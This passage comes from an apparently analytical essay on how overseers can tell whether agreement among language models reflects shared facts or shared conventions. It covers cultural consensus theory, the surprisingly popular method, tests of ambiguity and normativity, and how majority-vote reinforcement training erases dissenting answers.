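The match formula contains only the two models' competences and the number of options, not whether the answers are true. If two models each know 90% of the answers to 1,000 four-option questions about chemistry, they will agree on about 858. They will also agree on about 858 of 1,000 four-option questions about table manners if each has learned 90% of the same society's customs. This amount of agreement is equally probable whether the answer key records facts or customs (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't favour either explanation.

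Collecting more answers makes the estimated key more precise, but it doesn't help an overseer separate facts from customs, because the expected pattern is the same under both explanations. To separate them, the overseer needs outside information or has to change the question or the respondents.

This wasn't a problem for Romney and colleagues, who wanted to learn what a group believed. They also applied their method to interviews in a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had said which of 27 diseases were contagious. The method classified every disease as contagious or not contagious with more than 99.99% confidence. All 24 people said that measles was contagious and that gastritis wasn't. They were right about measles, but doctors now attribute many cases of gastritis to a bacterium that spreads between people. The confidence was justified in both cases because it was about what people in the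 town believed.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a similar model to estimate the reliability of language models without an answer key. It assumes that each question has a hidden true answer, and that each language model reports that answer with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random from the other answers the panel gave. An algorithm then finds the reliabilities that best explain the answers. When the panel is unanimous, the method accepts its answer and leaves the question out of the estimation, so it can't help an overseer decide whether to trust a unanimous panel.

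### Testing for a single shared key

Researchers can use cultural consensus theory to detect that respondents don't share a key. If the theory's assumptions hold, the corrected agreement of every pair is the product of the two respondents' competences, so one number per respondent explains the whole table of pairs. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds the pattern that explains the most agreement, then the pattern that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The *eigenvalue* of a pattern measures how much it explains. If respondents share one key, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and every respondent should have a positive score on the first pattern. Some researchers require a ratio above 3.

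Romney and colleagues reported these results, as eigenvalues for the students and as shares of the variation for the Guatemalans:

| Questions | First pattern | Second pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (41 students) | 13.95 | 2.71 | 5.1 |
| Which diseases are contagious (24 Guatemalans) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 8.6 |
| Which diseases need cold remedies (23 Guatemalans) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

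The beliefs about hot and cold remedies failed the test, and 11 people had negative scores on the first pattern. The researchers checked whether the other 12 formed a culture of their own, but that group failed too. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about the remedies. A high ratio isn't a sign that the key is true, because the beliefs about contagion passed more clearly than the general-knowledge quiz, even though every quiz question was factual and the students' key was almost entirely correct.

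The test can also miss real divisions. Suppose two groups of equal size and competence D have keys that conflict on a share f of yes-or-no questions. The corrected agreement is D² within a group and D²(1 − 2f) between groups. If we ignore random noise, the ratio of the eigenvalues is (1 − f)/f. When the keys conflict on half of the questions, the ratio is 1 and the panel fails the test, as it should. The ratio rises to 3 when they conflict on a quarter of the questions and to 9 when they conflict on a tenth. A panel of American and Chinese models that took opposite sides on a few geopolitical questions in a long questionnaire would pass easily.

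Where there are several answer keys, researchers can estimate each one. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) presents a method that sorts respondents into groups, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and infers a key for each group. For example, some people think of a leader as authoritative and decisive, while others expect a leader to decide together with the team. Gürkan and Suchow say that a consensus on such a matter defines an "intersubjective truth", so there can be several "ground truths" at once.

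Finding two answer keys doesn't prove that a question has no single right answer. If some students learned history from an accurate textbook and others from one full of wrong dates, their answers would also form two groups, and the analysis couldn't show which group had the right dates.

### Consensus among personas of one model

Researchers now use the theory to study language models. In their study of the World Values Survey, Pothugunta and Lalor also put people's and models' answers in the same table and estimated everyone's competence together. On some topics, the models' estimated competence was higher than people's, but they warn that this means only that the models were closer to the majority's answers, not that they knew the culture better. They add that the method can't meaningfully estimate differences in competence when all the answers are the same.

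An experiment shows how little the eigenvalue test can reveal about independence. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to bring a model's moral choices closer to those of people in 20 countries. For each country, they prompted one model to answer as four personas: a young, a middle-aged and an older adult, and a typical citizen. The personas' values came from the World Values Survey. Each persona answered 310 dilemmas about whom to spare in a car crash. The researchers describe these dilemmas as having no factual answer.

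They used the eigenvalue test to check that the personas weren't four unrelated caricatures. All 20 panels passed for both models they tested this way. The median ratios were 23.3 and 22.2, far higher than those for the students and the Guatemalans. However, the ratio also depends on the size of the panel and the details of the calculation.

This result is a warning because each panel was one model given four slightly different prompts. The descriptions of the four American personas differed only in the age label and two clauses, one about national pride and one about contested moral choices. The theory assumes that respondents answer independently, which these personas plainly didn't. The test couldn't detect this, because respondents who copy one another fit a single key very well. Dao-Sy and colleagues report that the personas split on about one dilemma in ten.

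The consensus may not even have reflected the countries' own views. The choices the method produced for each country matched those of real people there no better than those of people in a randomly assigned country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the method a different country's profile, the results became only slightly worse on average. The correct profile did better than a random one in just 11 of the 20 countries with one model and 12 with the other. The researchers conclude that the content of the profiles matters but that the profiles don't represent the countries accurately.

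Panels of different models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses nine models from eight laboratories as a panel of experts on political positions, and treats their diversity as an assumption that needs testing.

### Asking respondents to predict one another

An overseer can also collect more than answers. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a way to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, explains that each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions, and their answer earns an information score:

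log(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose a restaurant asks whether its new soup is tasty. The average prediction is that 30% will say yes and 70% no, but 40% say yes. With natural logarithms, everyone who said yes scores log(0.40/0.30) ≈ 0.29, and everyone who said no scores log(0.60/0.70) ≈ −0.15.

Honest answers have the best expected score because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who likes the soup will give a higher estimate of how many people like it than someone who dislikes it. The person who likes it will therefore expect that the crowd as a whole probably underestimates that number, so "yes" has the best expected score for them. The proof assumes that respondents share the same background knowledge, reason perfectly from it, and expect everyone else to be honest.

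Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to find right answers. Their *surprisingly popular* method selects the answer that more people give than people predicted. Their best-known example is "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the method with these made-up numbers:

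| Respondents | Share of the crowd | Share they expect to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Those who say yes | 80% | 95% |
| Those who say no | 20% | 80% |

The average predicted share for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". The actual shares are 80% and 20%. The method selects "no" because it is more popular than predicted, even though "yes" got more votes.

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say yes, and if it is, 90% do. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict something between the two. In reality Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% say yes, which is below the average prediction. The researchers prove that, with ideal respondents, the method always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. They also prove that no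 method using only votes and confidence can do this, because two questions with opposite right answers can produce the same votes and confidence levels.

On 490 items, including state capitals, photographs of skin lesions and prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% for a set of general-knowledge questions.

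### When there is no fact to recover

One of the best uses of the truth serum is to elicit honest opinions on questions that have no factual answer. If 40% of the diners honestly say they like the soup, the restaurant has learned something about its customers. Using the serum on language models is less straightforward, because a model has no incentive to score well unless training provides one.

The surprisingly popular method gives an answer whether or not the question has a correct one. For the soup it selects "yes", because 40% of people answered "yes" and the prediction was 30%. This shows only that more people like the soup than expected. The method's proof requires one possible world in which "yes" is correct and another in which it isn't, but the possible worlds diners imagine may differ only in how many people like the soup.

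A moral realist could reply that there are two possible worlds even for a moral question, such as one where reading a partner's messages is wrong and one where it isn't. But respondents would also have to know roughly how many people would say it is wrong in each world. People can estimate how many would name Philadelphia if it really were the capital, but it is much harder to estimate how many would condemn reading a partner's messages if it weren't wrong.

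Prelec and colleagues suggest using their method for panel decisions about artistic merit and for legal or historical disputes. Their experiments don't test these uses. In the art study, respondents estimated the market prices of 90 works, and the researchers could check those estimates. The researchers also asked whether respondents liked each work, but didn't use those answers in the paper.

For underdetermined questions, the researchers recommend indexing the question to the evidence by asking what is more likely "given current evidence". The method would then be used to find what the evidence supports, even if that is false, like the unseen planet astronomers once proposed near Mercury.

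### Pooling the answers of language models

Language models might seem well suited to such methods, since an overseer can ask them for predictions as easily as for answers. Goel adapted the idea to a single model by dividing the probability it gives an answer after the question by the probability it gives the same answer after only a question mark. A model asked which Dutch city is the seat of government may lean towards Amsterdam because that name is more common. The division corrects for this and favours The Hague. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, both now very old, by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Goel discusses truth only for questions with clearly correct or incorrect answers.

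Denisov-Blanch and colleagues got worse results when they compared five ways of pooling answers:

- take the majority vote
- take the most confident answer
- weight each vote by the model's stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expected the answer to be
- take the surprisingly popular answer

Five open models each answered 335 yes-or-no or true-or-false questions from four benchmarks 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. None of the five rules for combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every rule performed at the level of chance.

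Results for individual models varied by benchmark. Taking the majority of gpt-oss-20B's 25 answers raised its accuracy on factual questions from 74% to 80%, but lowered its accuracy on commonsense questions from 63% to 39%. Voting can lower accuracy because when a model answers a question correctly only 40% of the time, its wrong answers will usually outnumber its right ones. But three of the four models with results for the commonsense questions lost between 23 and 24 points each, a drop so uniform that it might reflect a scoring problem.

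The models' predictions of how models would vote correlated strongly with the actual votes, but their confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. This is a problem for the surprisingly popular method, which needs an informed minority that knows the right answer and expects to be outvoted. The researchers rarely found one. If all the models shared a misconception or a convention, and correctly predicted that the others shared it too, no answer would get more votes than predicted.

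The results for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, are difficult to interpret. According to the main text, the surprisingly popular signal pointed away from the truth on this benchmark, and selecting the *less* surprising answer was right 80% of the time. In an appendix, however, the method is said to yield "large gains" on the same benchmark. For individual models, the method did only slightly better than a single answer for three and worse for two.

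Both descriptions might refer to the same result. If the reversed rule was right 80% of the time, the original rule was right about 20% of the time, which is far below chance. But 20% would still be a large gain over the 5.7% accuracy that the paper gives for this benchmark, apparently for pooled answers. Only 35 of the questions came from this benchmark, so the gain would be about five questions. The benchmark also excludes questions that leading models could answer, which favours questions with tempting wrong answers. A rule that reverses the models' verdicts will do well on such questions even if it contains no knowledge.

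*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) nevertheless proves that, under its assumptions, a different inverse rule beats majority voting on average, and that majority voting beats the surprisingly popular method. Its rule infers the predictions from how the models' answers vary together. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their reversed rule did no better than chance on their other three benchmarks, so an overseer would need to know in advance when to reverse the verdict. They suggest using predicted consensus as a warning instead, so that if models predict that everyone will agree on a risky question, the overseer could look for outside evidence before accepting the answer.

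## Tests that separate these questions from factual ones

An overseer needs more than a table of answers to tell whether models agree because they share knowledge or because they share a custom. The overseer can change the question, ask different respondents, look for an independent way to check the answers, or examine what happens inside a model. These tests can flag a question that has one right answer (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that doesn't (a miss).

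### A criterion in two parts

When models agree on an answer, an overseer can ask:

1. Would the answer have been different if customs or the models' training had been different, while the facts stayed the same?
2. If so, could evidence that both sides accept settle the difference?

If a model trained on different text would have given a different answer, and no shared evidence could settle the difference, the question as asked probably has no single right answer. For example, Swedish text from before 1967 would teach a model that people should drive on the left, and later text would teach it that they should drive on the right. No fact about roads or accidents would show that either answer is incorrect.

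The second part is necessary because training affects factual answers too. A model trained only on text from before 1846 would answer that no planet lies beyond Uranus, and probably also that women shouldn't vote. Today's models give different answers to both questions, so the first part alone can't separate them. A telescope can settle whether Neptune exists, but no observation can settle whether women should vote, although evidence could correct some of the false beliefs about women that people used as arguments.

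"Could" means in principle. Nobody can now count the hairs on Napoleon's head, but a count in 1821 would have given the answer. The evidence must also bear on the question as asked. Someone who explains that they meant men's football has chosen one of several questions, not found evidence about the original one.

A moral realist can object that a moral question might have one right answer even if no shared evidence could settle it. The criterion can't rule that out. It identifies questions on which an overseer can't check the answer the models agree on, whether or not a moral truth exists.

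### Rewording and reordering

The easiest test is to ask the same question in different words, or with the options in a different order. If the model's answer changes even though the meaning hasn't, the model has no firm answer, possibly because the question has no single right one.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, tried this with their MoralChoice survey, which has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. Each scenario offers two actions. The researchers gave the survey to 28 models, all now far behind the best. They put each question in six forms, combining three ways of asking with both orders of the actions, and sampled five or ten answers per form.

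They measured uncertainty by entropy, which here runs from 0 bits for a model that always picks the same action to 1 for an even split. A model can split evenly for two very different reasons, so they used two measures:

- The average entropy within each form (QF-E) is high if the model is undecided even when the wording stays the same.
- The consistency across forms (QF-C) is 1 if every form produces the same split, and falls as the forms diverge.

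Suppose one model tosses a coin every time, and another always picks whichever action comes first. Over the six forms, both choose each action half of the time. The coin-tosser has an entropy of 1 and a consistency of 1. The other model has an entropy of 0 and a consistency of 0, because reversing the order reverses its choice. In general,

overall entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C),

so the two measures divide a model's uncertainty into indecision and sensitivity to wording. Only the indecision could tell an overseer something about the question.

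Most models confidently chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in clear scenarios, in three OpenAI models because of the wording. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios too, splitting about 80/20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 for every pair. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. An overseer who used the test on these leading models would have missed many of the ambiguous cases.

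Such misses now seem more likely. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 newer models. In the typical scenario, 19 of the models favoured the action that followed the moral rule, and most companies' newer releases favoured it more decisively than their older ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied the entropy measure to other moral and subjective scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o answered consistently, while OpenAI's o3 varied more, although all four had been told to take a clear stance.

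Changing a dilemma's point of view or the instructions alters models' verdicts more often than changing small details. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without any edits. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Changing only the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect, with verdicts matching only 67.6% of the time. The flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous dilemmas, especially those where the model had blamed nobody. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) also found that models' moral choices depended on whether they were judging a single option or choosing among several.

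However, deciding which changes ought to be irrelevant takes a moral judgement. When Sauter and Schirmer replaced a stranger with a family member, or stressed the benefits or the suffering involved, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People who think we owe more to our families would say that replacing the stranger changed the question, while those who think everyone counts equally would say that an irrelevant detail swayed the model.

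Tests on weak models can wrongly flag a clear question as one with no single right answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before MoralChoice scenarios. Unpleasant passages made a small Llama model over 30 percentage points less likely to follow the moral rule, even in clear scenarios. Pleasant and neutral passages also made it less likely to follow the rule, which suggests that any extra text disrupted its answers.

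A model can also look stable because it missed a change in meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ by as little as one letter. In one pair, a person cuts off an elder's beard either to shame him or to shave him. An overseer could mix a few such pairs into the test and distrust the stability of any model that gives both sentences in a pair the same verdict.

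### Listing the readings

Rewording a question seldom reveals a model's default reading, because the model may adopt the same one in every version. An overseer can instead ask the model to list the possible readings and answer the question under each one. If the answers differ, the question needs clarifying. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor. If one building has both, the ambiguity does no harm until someone asks "How tall is it?"

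*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. A model that knows nothing about women's football might answer "four" to two different readings of the World Cup question, which would hide the ambiguity. It might also answer differently when the same reading is worded in two ways, which would make a clear question look ambiguous. The paper's method has a model list clarifications of the question, merges those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the resulting set is spread, without answering any of them.

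They compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a random clear one. Guessing scores 50%. Across three collections of questions, their method scored 63.3% and the best method that used answers scored 60.9%, so neither is reliable. An overseer would still want the answers, because they show whether the ambiguity affects the result.

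The test misses any reading the model fails to list, and it wrongly flags questions when the model lists far-fetched ones. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could be about Canadian or Australian money, though most people who ask mean the American bill. Nahum and colleagues therefore also tried having a model estimate how plausible each reading is.

### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

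Researchers call a model's uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge would remove it, and *aleatoric* if it belongs to the question. The difference matters in practice because a model can look up a missing fact, but it has to ask the user what an ambiguous question means. A common way to separate the two is to see how much uncertainty remains once someone specifies the reading:

uncertainty from the question = total entropy − average entropy once the reading is fixed.

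Suppose a model is asked how many World Cups Germany has won, and it answers "four" half of the time and "two" the other half. If it always answers "four" about the men's team and "two" about the women's, the total entropy of 1 bit falls to zero after clarification, so all of the uncertainty came from the question. Suppose a second model answers "four" half of the time and "three" the other half, however the question is clarified. Then the whole bit remains, and the uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

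The calculation fails for a model that always answers "four", because its total entropy is 0 and there is nothing to divide. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that this happens often. Models settled on one arbitrary reading, so they seemed more certain about ambiguous questions than about questions they got wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) showed that methods that estimate uncertainty well on unambiguous questions do little better than chance on ambiguous ones.

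Questions with several right answers can cause the opposite problem. A model that gives a different prime each time it is asked for one between 10 and 20 looks uncertain, though it may be able to list all four. *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty measures became less accurate on such questions, and that their accuracy fell more than it did on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates ambiguity separately and then uses that estimate to correct the uncertainty score. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes pooling the answers of several models to isolate the uncertainty that comes from the question. Pooling won't help if the models all interpret an ambiguous question the same way by default.

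*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division of uncertainty into two kinds too crude for language models. Normative questions are one reason to agree. Someone who can't decide whether to read a partner's messages may know all the facts and understand the question, so neither searching for more information nor clarifying the question would help.

### Changing the standard

An overseer can test a question like "Is this code good?" by naming different standards and seeing whether the answer changes. The answer may be yes for a script that someone will run once and no for a bank's payment system. If the same code gets different answers for different purposes, the original question left out which purpose was meant.

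Naming a standard can make people agree too. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.32–0.36 when they chose the preferable action, but 0.92 when they chose what was best for the person described in the dilemma. They could evidently tell what would benefit that person, so most of their disagreement must have been about something else, such as how to weigh that person's interests against other people's.

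The test wrongly flags a factual question when a model reports someone's beliefs instead of applying a standard. A model asked to respond as a medieval astronomer will answer that the sun goes round the earth, but the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. The second part of the criterion rules out this mistake, because observations can settle the question. The test also misses questions that depend on a standard when all the standards give the same answer. Theft is illegal in both Japan and France, so comparing their laws wouldn't reveal that "Is theft wrong?" depends on a standard.

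### Comparing with the spread of human answers

If careful people answer a question differently, it may not have a single right answer. When people who label data disagree for valid reasons, researchers call this *human label variation* and distinguish it from errors, such as misunderstanding the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets that record which responses people prefer. People disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and less than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to error. So at least part of the disagreement was genuine in over a fifth of all examples.

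Researchers can separate legitimate variation in labels from error by asking people to explain the labels they chose. *EVADE* (2025) describes an earlier project in which annotators returned for a second round and judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label without a valid explanation is probably a mistake. If two labels both have valid explanations, the item probably has more than one defensible answer. *EVADE* tests whether language models can write and judge the explanations instead.

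Overseers rarely have human answers to every question, but disagreement among models might be a substitute. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, deciding, for example, whether a text was about taxes. They gave 13 models the same instructions and measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. In the studies where people agreed more overall, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that the three researchers labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts they labelled differently.

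The models disagreed more on texts that divided people. But an 11-to-2 split among 13 models already gives a disagreement score of 0.26. An overseer who looked only for a large majority would often have found one even on these texts.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether vague instructions caused the disagreement. For one task, judging whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, but two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions.

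Developers can also train a model to predict such disagreement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for stating a confidence that matched the split among annotators. If three of five annotators call a post offensive, the model earns the most reward for answering "offensive" with 60% confidence, and stating 90% lowers the reward by 0.3. The training brought the models' confidence closer to the human split on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness without making their labels less accurate. An overseer could treat low confidence from such a model as a warning that people, or at least people like the annotators, would disagree.

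Five annotators give only a rough measure of public disagreement, though. If the public is evenly divided, at least four of five people chosen at random will still agree 37.5% of the time, so the test will miss many divisive questions. It also misses customs that everyone shares. And it wrongly flags hard factual questions, where people disagree because many don't know the answer.

### Asking models with different training

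Asking a model with different training is the most direct way to test the first part of the criterion. In Scherrer and colleagues' survey, the open models had learned to follow instructions from academic tasks, without training on human preferences. They mostly remained uncertain about ambiguous scenarios, and none had a correlation above 0.28 with any of the four models that agreed so closely with one another. The researchers suspect that preference training led those four to agree. But the open models also came from different companies and were often smaller, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

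*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine later models on a range of tests, including MoralChoice. The models behaved consistently on reasoning tasks, but their answers to preference questions varied considerably between models. An overseer could use this contrast to find questions that may have no single right answer, but the contrast disappears when the models were trained similarly, as the four leading models in the 2023 survey may have been.

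Comparing languages requires controls, because a bad translation can change an answer. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used nine languages and 24 short stories. In 15, the right course might depend on how well a country's institutions work. In the other nine, the controls, it shouldn't. Each story had a direct translation and a more natural one. If answers to the control stories also differed between languages, the cause would probably be the language rather than the institutions. The paper's first study described the institutions in every prompt. Its second added a condition that left them ambiguous, so a model might rely on what speakers of that language usually assume.

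Historical text would provide a larger contrast. A model trained only on text from before 1900 would answer many moral questions differently, but it would also have no information about antibiotics. The test therefore wrongly flags factual questions when the other model lacks the relevant information. It also misses conventions that all available text shares. Models trained on any modern language would answer that a week has seven days, although people could have chosen another number.

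### Looking for an independent check

All the tests so far compare answers with other answers. According to *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty only sort its outputs into clusters. They show whether the model is consistent, but can't detect an answer that is stable but wrong.

To apply the second part of the criterion, an overseer has to look beyond the models' answers. Before reading them, the overseer can write down what calculation, measurement or record would show that an answer is wrong, and then ask whether someone who gave a different answer would have to accept that evidence. A computer can check whether 2^61 − 1 is prime, and anyone who said it wasn't would have to accept the result. A researcher could measure how often couples separate after one partner reads the other's messages, but someone who thinks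 people have a right to privacy whatever the consequences needn't accept the result as an answer to whether reading them is wrong.

An overseer may fail to find a check for a factual question because the evidence is lost, as with Napoleon's hairs, or because they don't know enough to think of the right check. Concluding that the question has no single right answer would then be a false alarm. The overseer can also miss a question that has no single right answer by using a check that measures something else. For example, they might use ticket sales to check which of two films was better and wrongly conclude that the question was factual, when sales only measure popularity.

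### Probing for "neither true nor false"

Researchers can also look inside a model with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal calculations. Many probes sort statements into true and false, so they can't label a statement as neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with three categories and tested it on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

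The researchers' true and false statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For "neither", they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes with two categories often confidently classified these invented statements as true or false, even when the researchers added an option to abstain. The new probe did better, including on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The researchers also found that "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites inside the models. When they shifted a model's internal state in the direction that the probe associated with truth, the correct word became more likely relative to a random one, so the model apparently uses this information.

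The models had never encountered Staakess, so the probe's "neither" label reflects a lack of knowledge. This is a problem for an overseer because the probe might wrongly flag any obscure fact, such as the location of a real village that the model hasn't read about. It might also miss a moral claim if training has taught the model to endorse it as firmly as a fact. To find out, researchers would have to test the probe on ambiguous and normative statements that the models know well.

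### The example questions

The table leaves out the probe because there are no results for it on questions like the five examples. For the other six tests, the table lists expected results, not experimental ones.

| Test | Is 2^61 − 1 prime? | Pick a number from 1 to 100 | Is it wrong to read a partner's messages? | How many World Cups has Germany won? | What comes after 1, 2, 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
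| Rewording | "Yes" every time | Favourite may change | Verdict may change with the narrator | "Four" every time | "8" every time |
| Listing readings | One | One | Several, depending on the suspicion | At least three | One, but several rules fit |
| Changing the standard or purpose | No change | Changes if the number should be lucky | Changes with the moral rule | Changes for a history of women's football | Changes if the subject is cutting pancakes |
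| Human answers | Agree after checking | Scattered | Divided | Mostly "four" | Mostly "8" |
| Different training | Only a weak model errs | Favourite may change | Verdict may change | Default reading may change | Preferred rule may change |
| Independent check | A calculation | None | None that both sides must accept | Match records, once someone picks a reading | None until someone gives the rule |

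Rewording the questions and looking at human answers would both group the World Cup question and the number sequence with the prime, because each has one answer that is much more familiar than the others. Changing the standard and looking for an independent check both separate the prime from all four of the other questions, but neither is enough alone, so an overseer needs several tests. Changing the standard works only if the overseer thinks of a standard that changes the answer, and looking for an independent check would also flag factual questions whose evidence is lost.

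### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose an overseer combines some of these tests into a filter and applies it to 1,000 questions, of which 300 lack a single right answer. The filter catches 80% of those 300 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 700:

| | No single right answer | One right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Kept | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

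Of the 690 questions the overseer keeps, 60 (about 9%) have no single right answer, down from 30% before filtering. The overseer also unnecessarily sets aside 70 factual questions.

Current methods may not be this good. If the scores that Nahum and colleagues' method gives to ambiguous and clear questions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 63% means that it catches about 21% of ambiguous questions when it wrongly flags 10% of clear ones. It would then miss about 236 of the 300 ambiguous questions, and these would make up 27% of the 866 questions it kept.

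Two moderate tests could together match the better filter. Suppose each catches 60% of questions with no single right answer and wrongly flags 5% of factual ones. If the overseer flags a question when either test does, the two together catch 84% and wrongly flag just under 10%. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, but a question with a strong default reading is likely to go unflagged by both the rewording test and a comparison with human answers.

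Models also tend to agree more often on the questions that a filter misses. Suppose they agree on half of the 630 factual questions that the better filter keeps, and on 90% of the 60 questions with no single right answer that it fails to remove. The overseer then sees 315 agreements on factual questions and 54 on the others, so questions with no single right answer make up 15% of the agreements but only 9% of the questions kept.

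Nakamura and colleagues recommend flagging a text whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative label, because missing an ambiguous text does more harm than flagging a clear one. Suppose an overseer wants to know what share of 100 texts express a certain view. If 40 clearly do, 50 clearly don't and 10 are ambiguous, the share is between 40% and 50%. Flagging five clear texts by mistake makes that range wider than necessary, but it still includes every defensible answer. Missing five ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow, and the overseer couldn't tell that from the result.

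## Training on agreement, and other ways to handle such questions

The questions that a filter misses matter more when the overseer also uses the answers to train the models. Someone who only reads that two models agree may draw one wrong conclusion. But if the overseer rewards the models for agreeing, they will agree more often in the future.

### A 60–40 split under majority reward

Suppose a model answers "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair?" with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. One training method samples many answers, treats the most common one as right and rewards the samples that match it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how far one round of this can move a model. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is at most

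p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Each round thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β). With β = 1.44 the factor is 2, so the odds of "yes" go from 3:2 to 3:1, then 6:1, and so on. Real training steps are smaller and take longer to get to the same place.

| Round | Share of "yes" | Chance that two answers match | Entropy |
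|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 52% | 0.97 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 86% | 76% | 0.59 bits |
| 3 | 92% | 86% | 0.39 bits |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 0.14 bits |

The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.98, although the model has learned nothing new about privacy or deception. It has only lost the variety in its answers that might have shown an overseer that the question was open. An overseer who put the matching rate into the two-model formula with k = 1 would still conclude that accuracy had risen from 60% to 98%.

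The answer a model favours at first doesn't always win. If training draws only eight samples and breaks ties at random, "no" wins the first vote 29% of the time. That win halves the odds of "yes", which puts "no" ahead at 57%. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that luck played a similar role in real training. They trained three small models on multiple-choice questions until one option reached a probability of 95%. When two options started close together, noise in the first few votes helped to decide between them. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its winner. Their questions had right answers, but the reward depends only on the votes, so two copies of one model could presumably become equally certain of opposite answers to a moral question.

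*JURY-RL* (2026) explains why dissenting answers disappear under GRPO, a common training algorithm that measures each reward against the average and spread of its group. As the majority grows, the bonus for matching it shrinks toward zero, while the penalty for each dissenting answer grows without limit. A dissenting answer scores about −1.2 when the majority is 60%, and about −4.9 when it is 96%.

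### Test-time reinforcement learning

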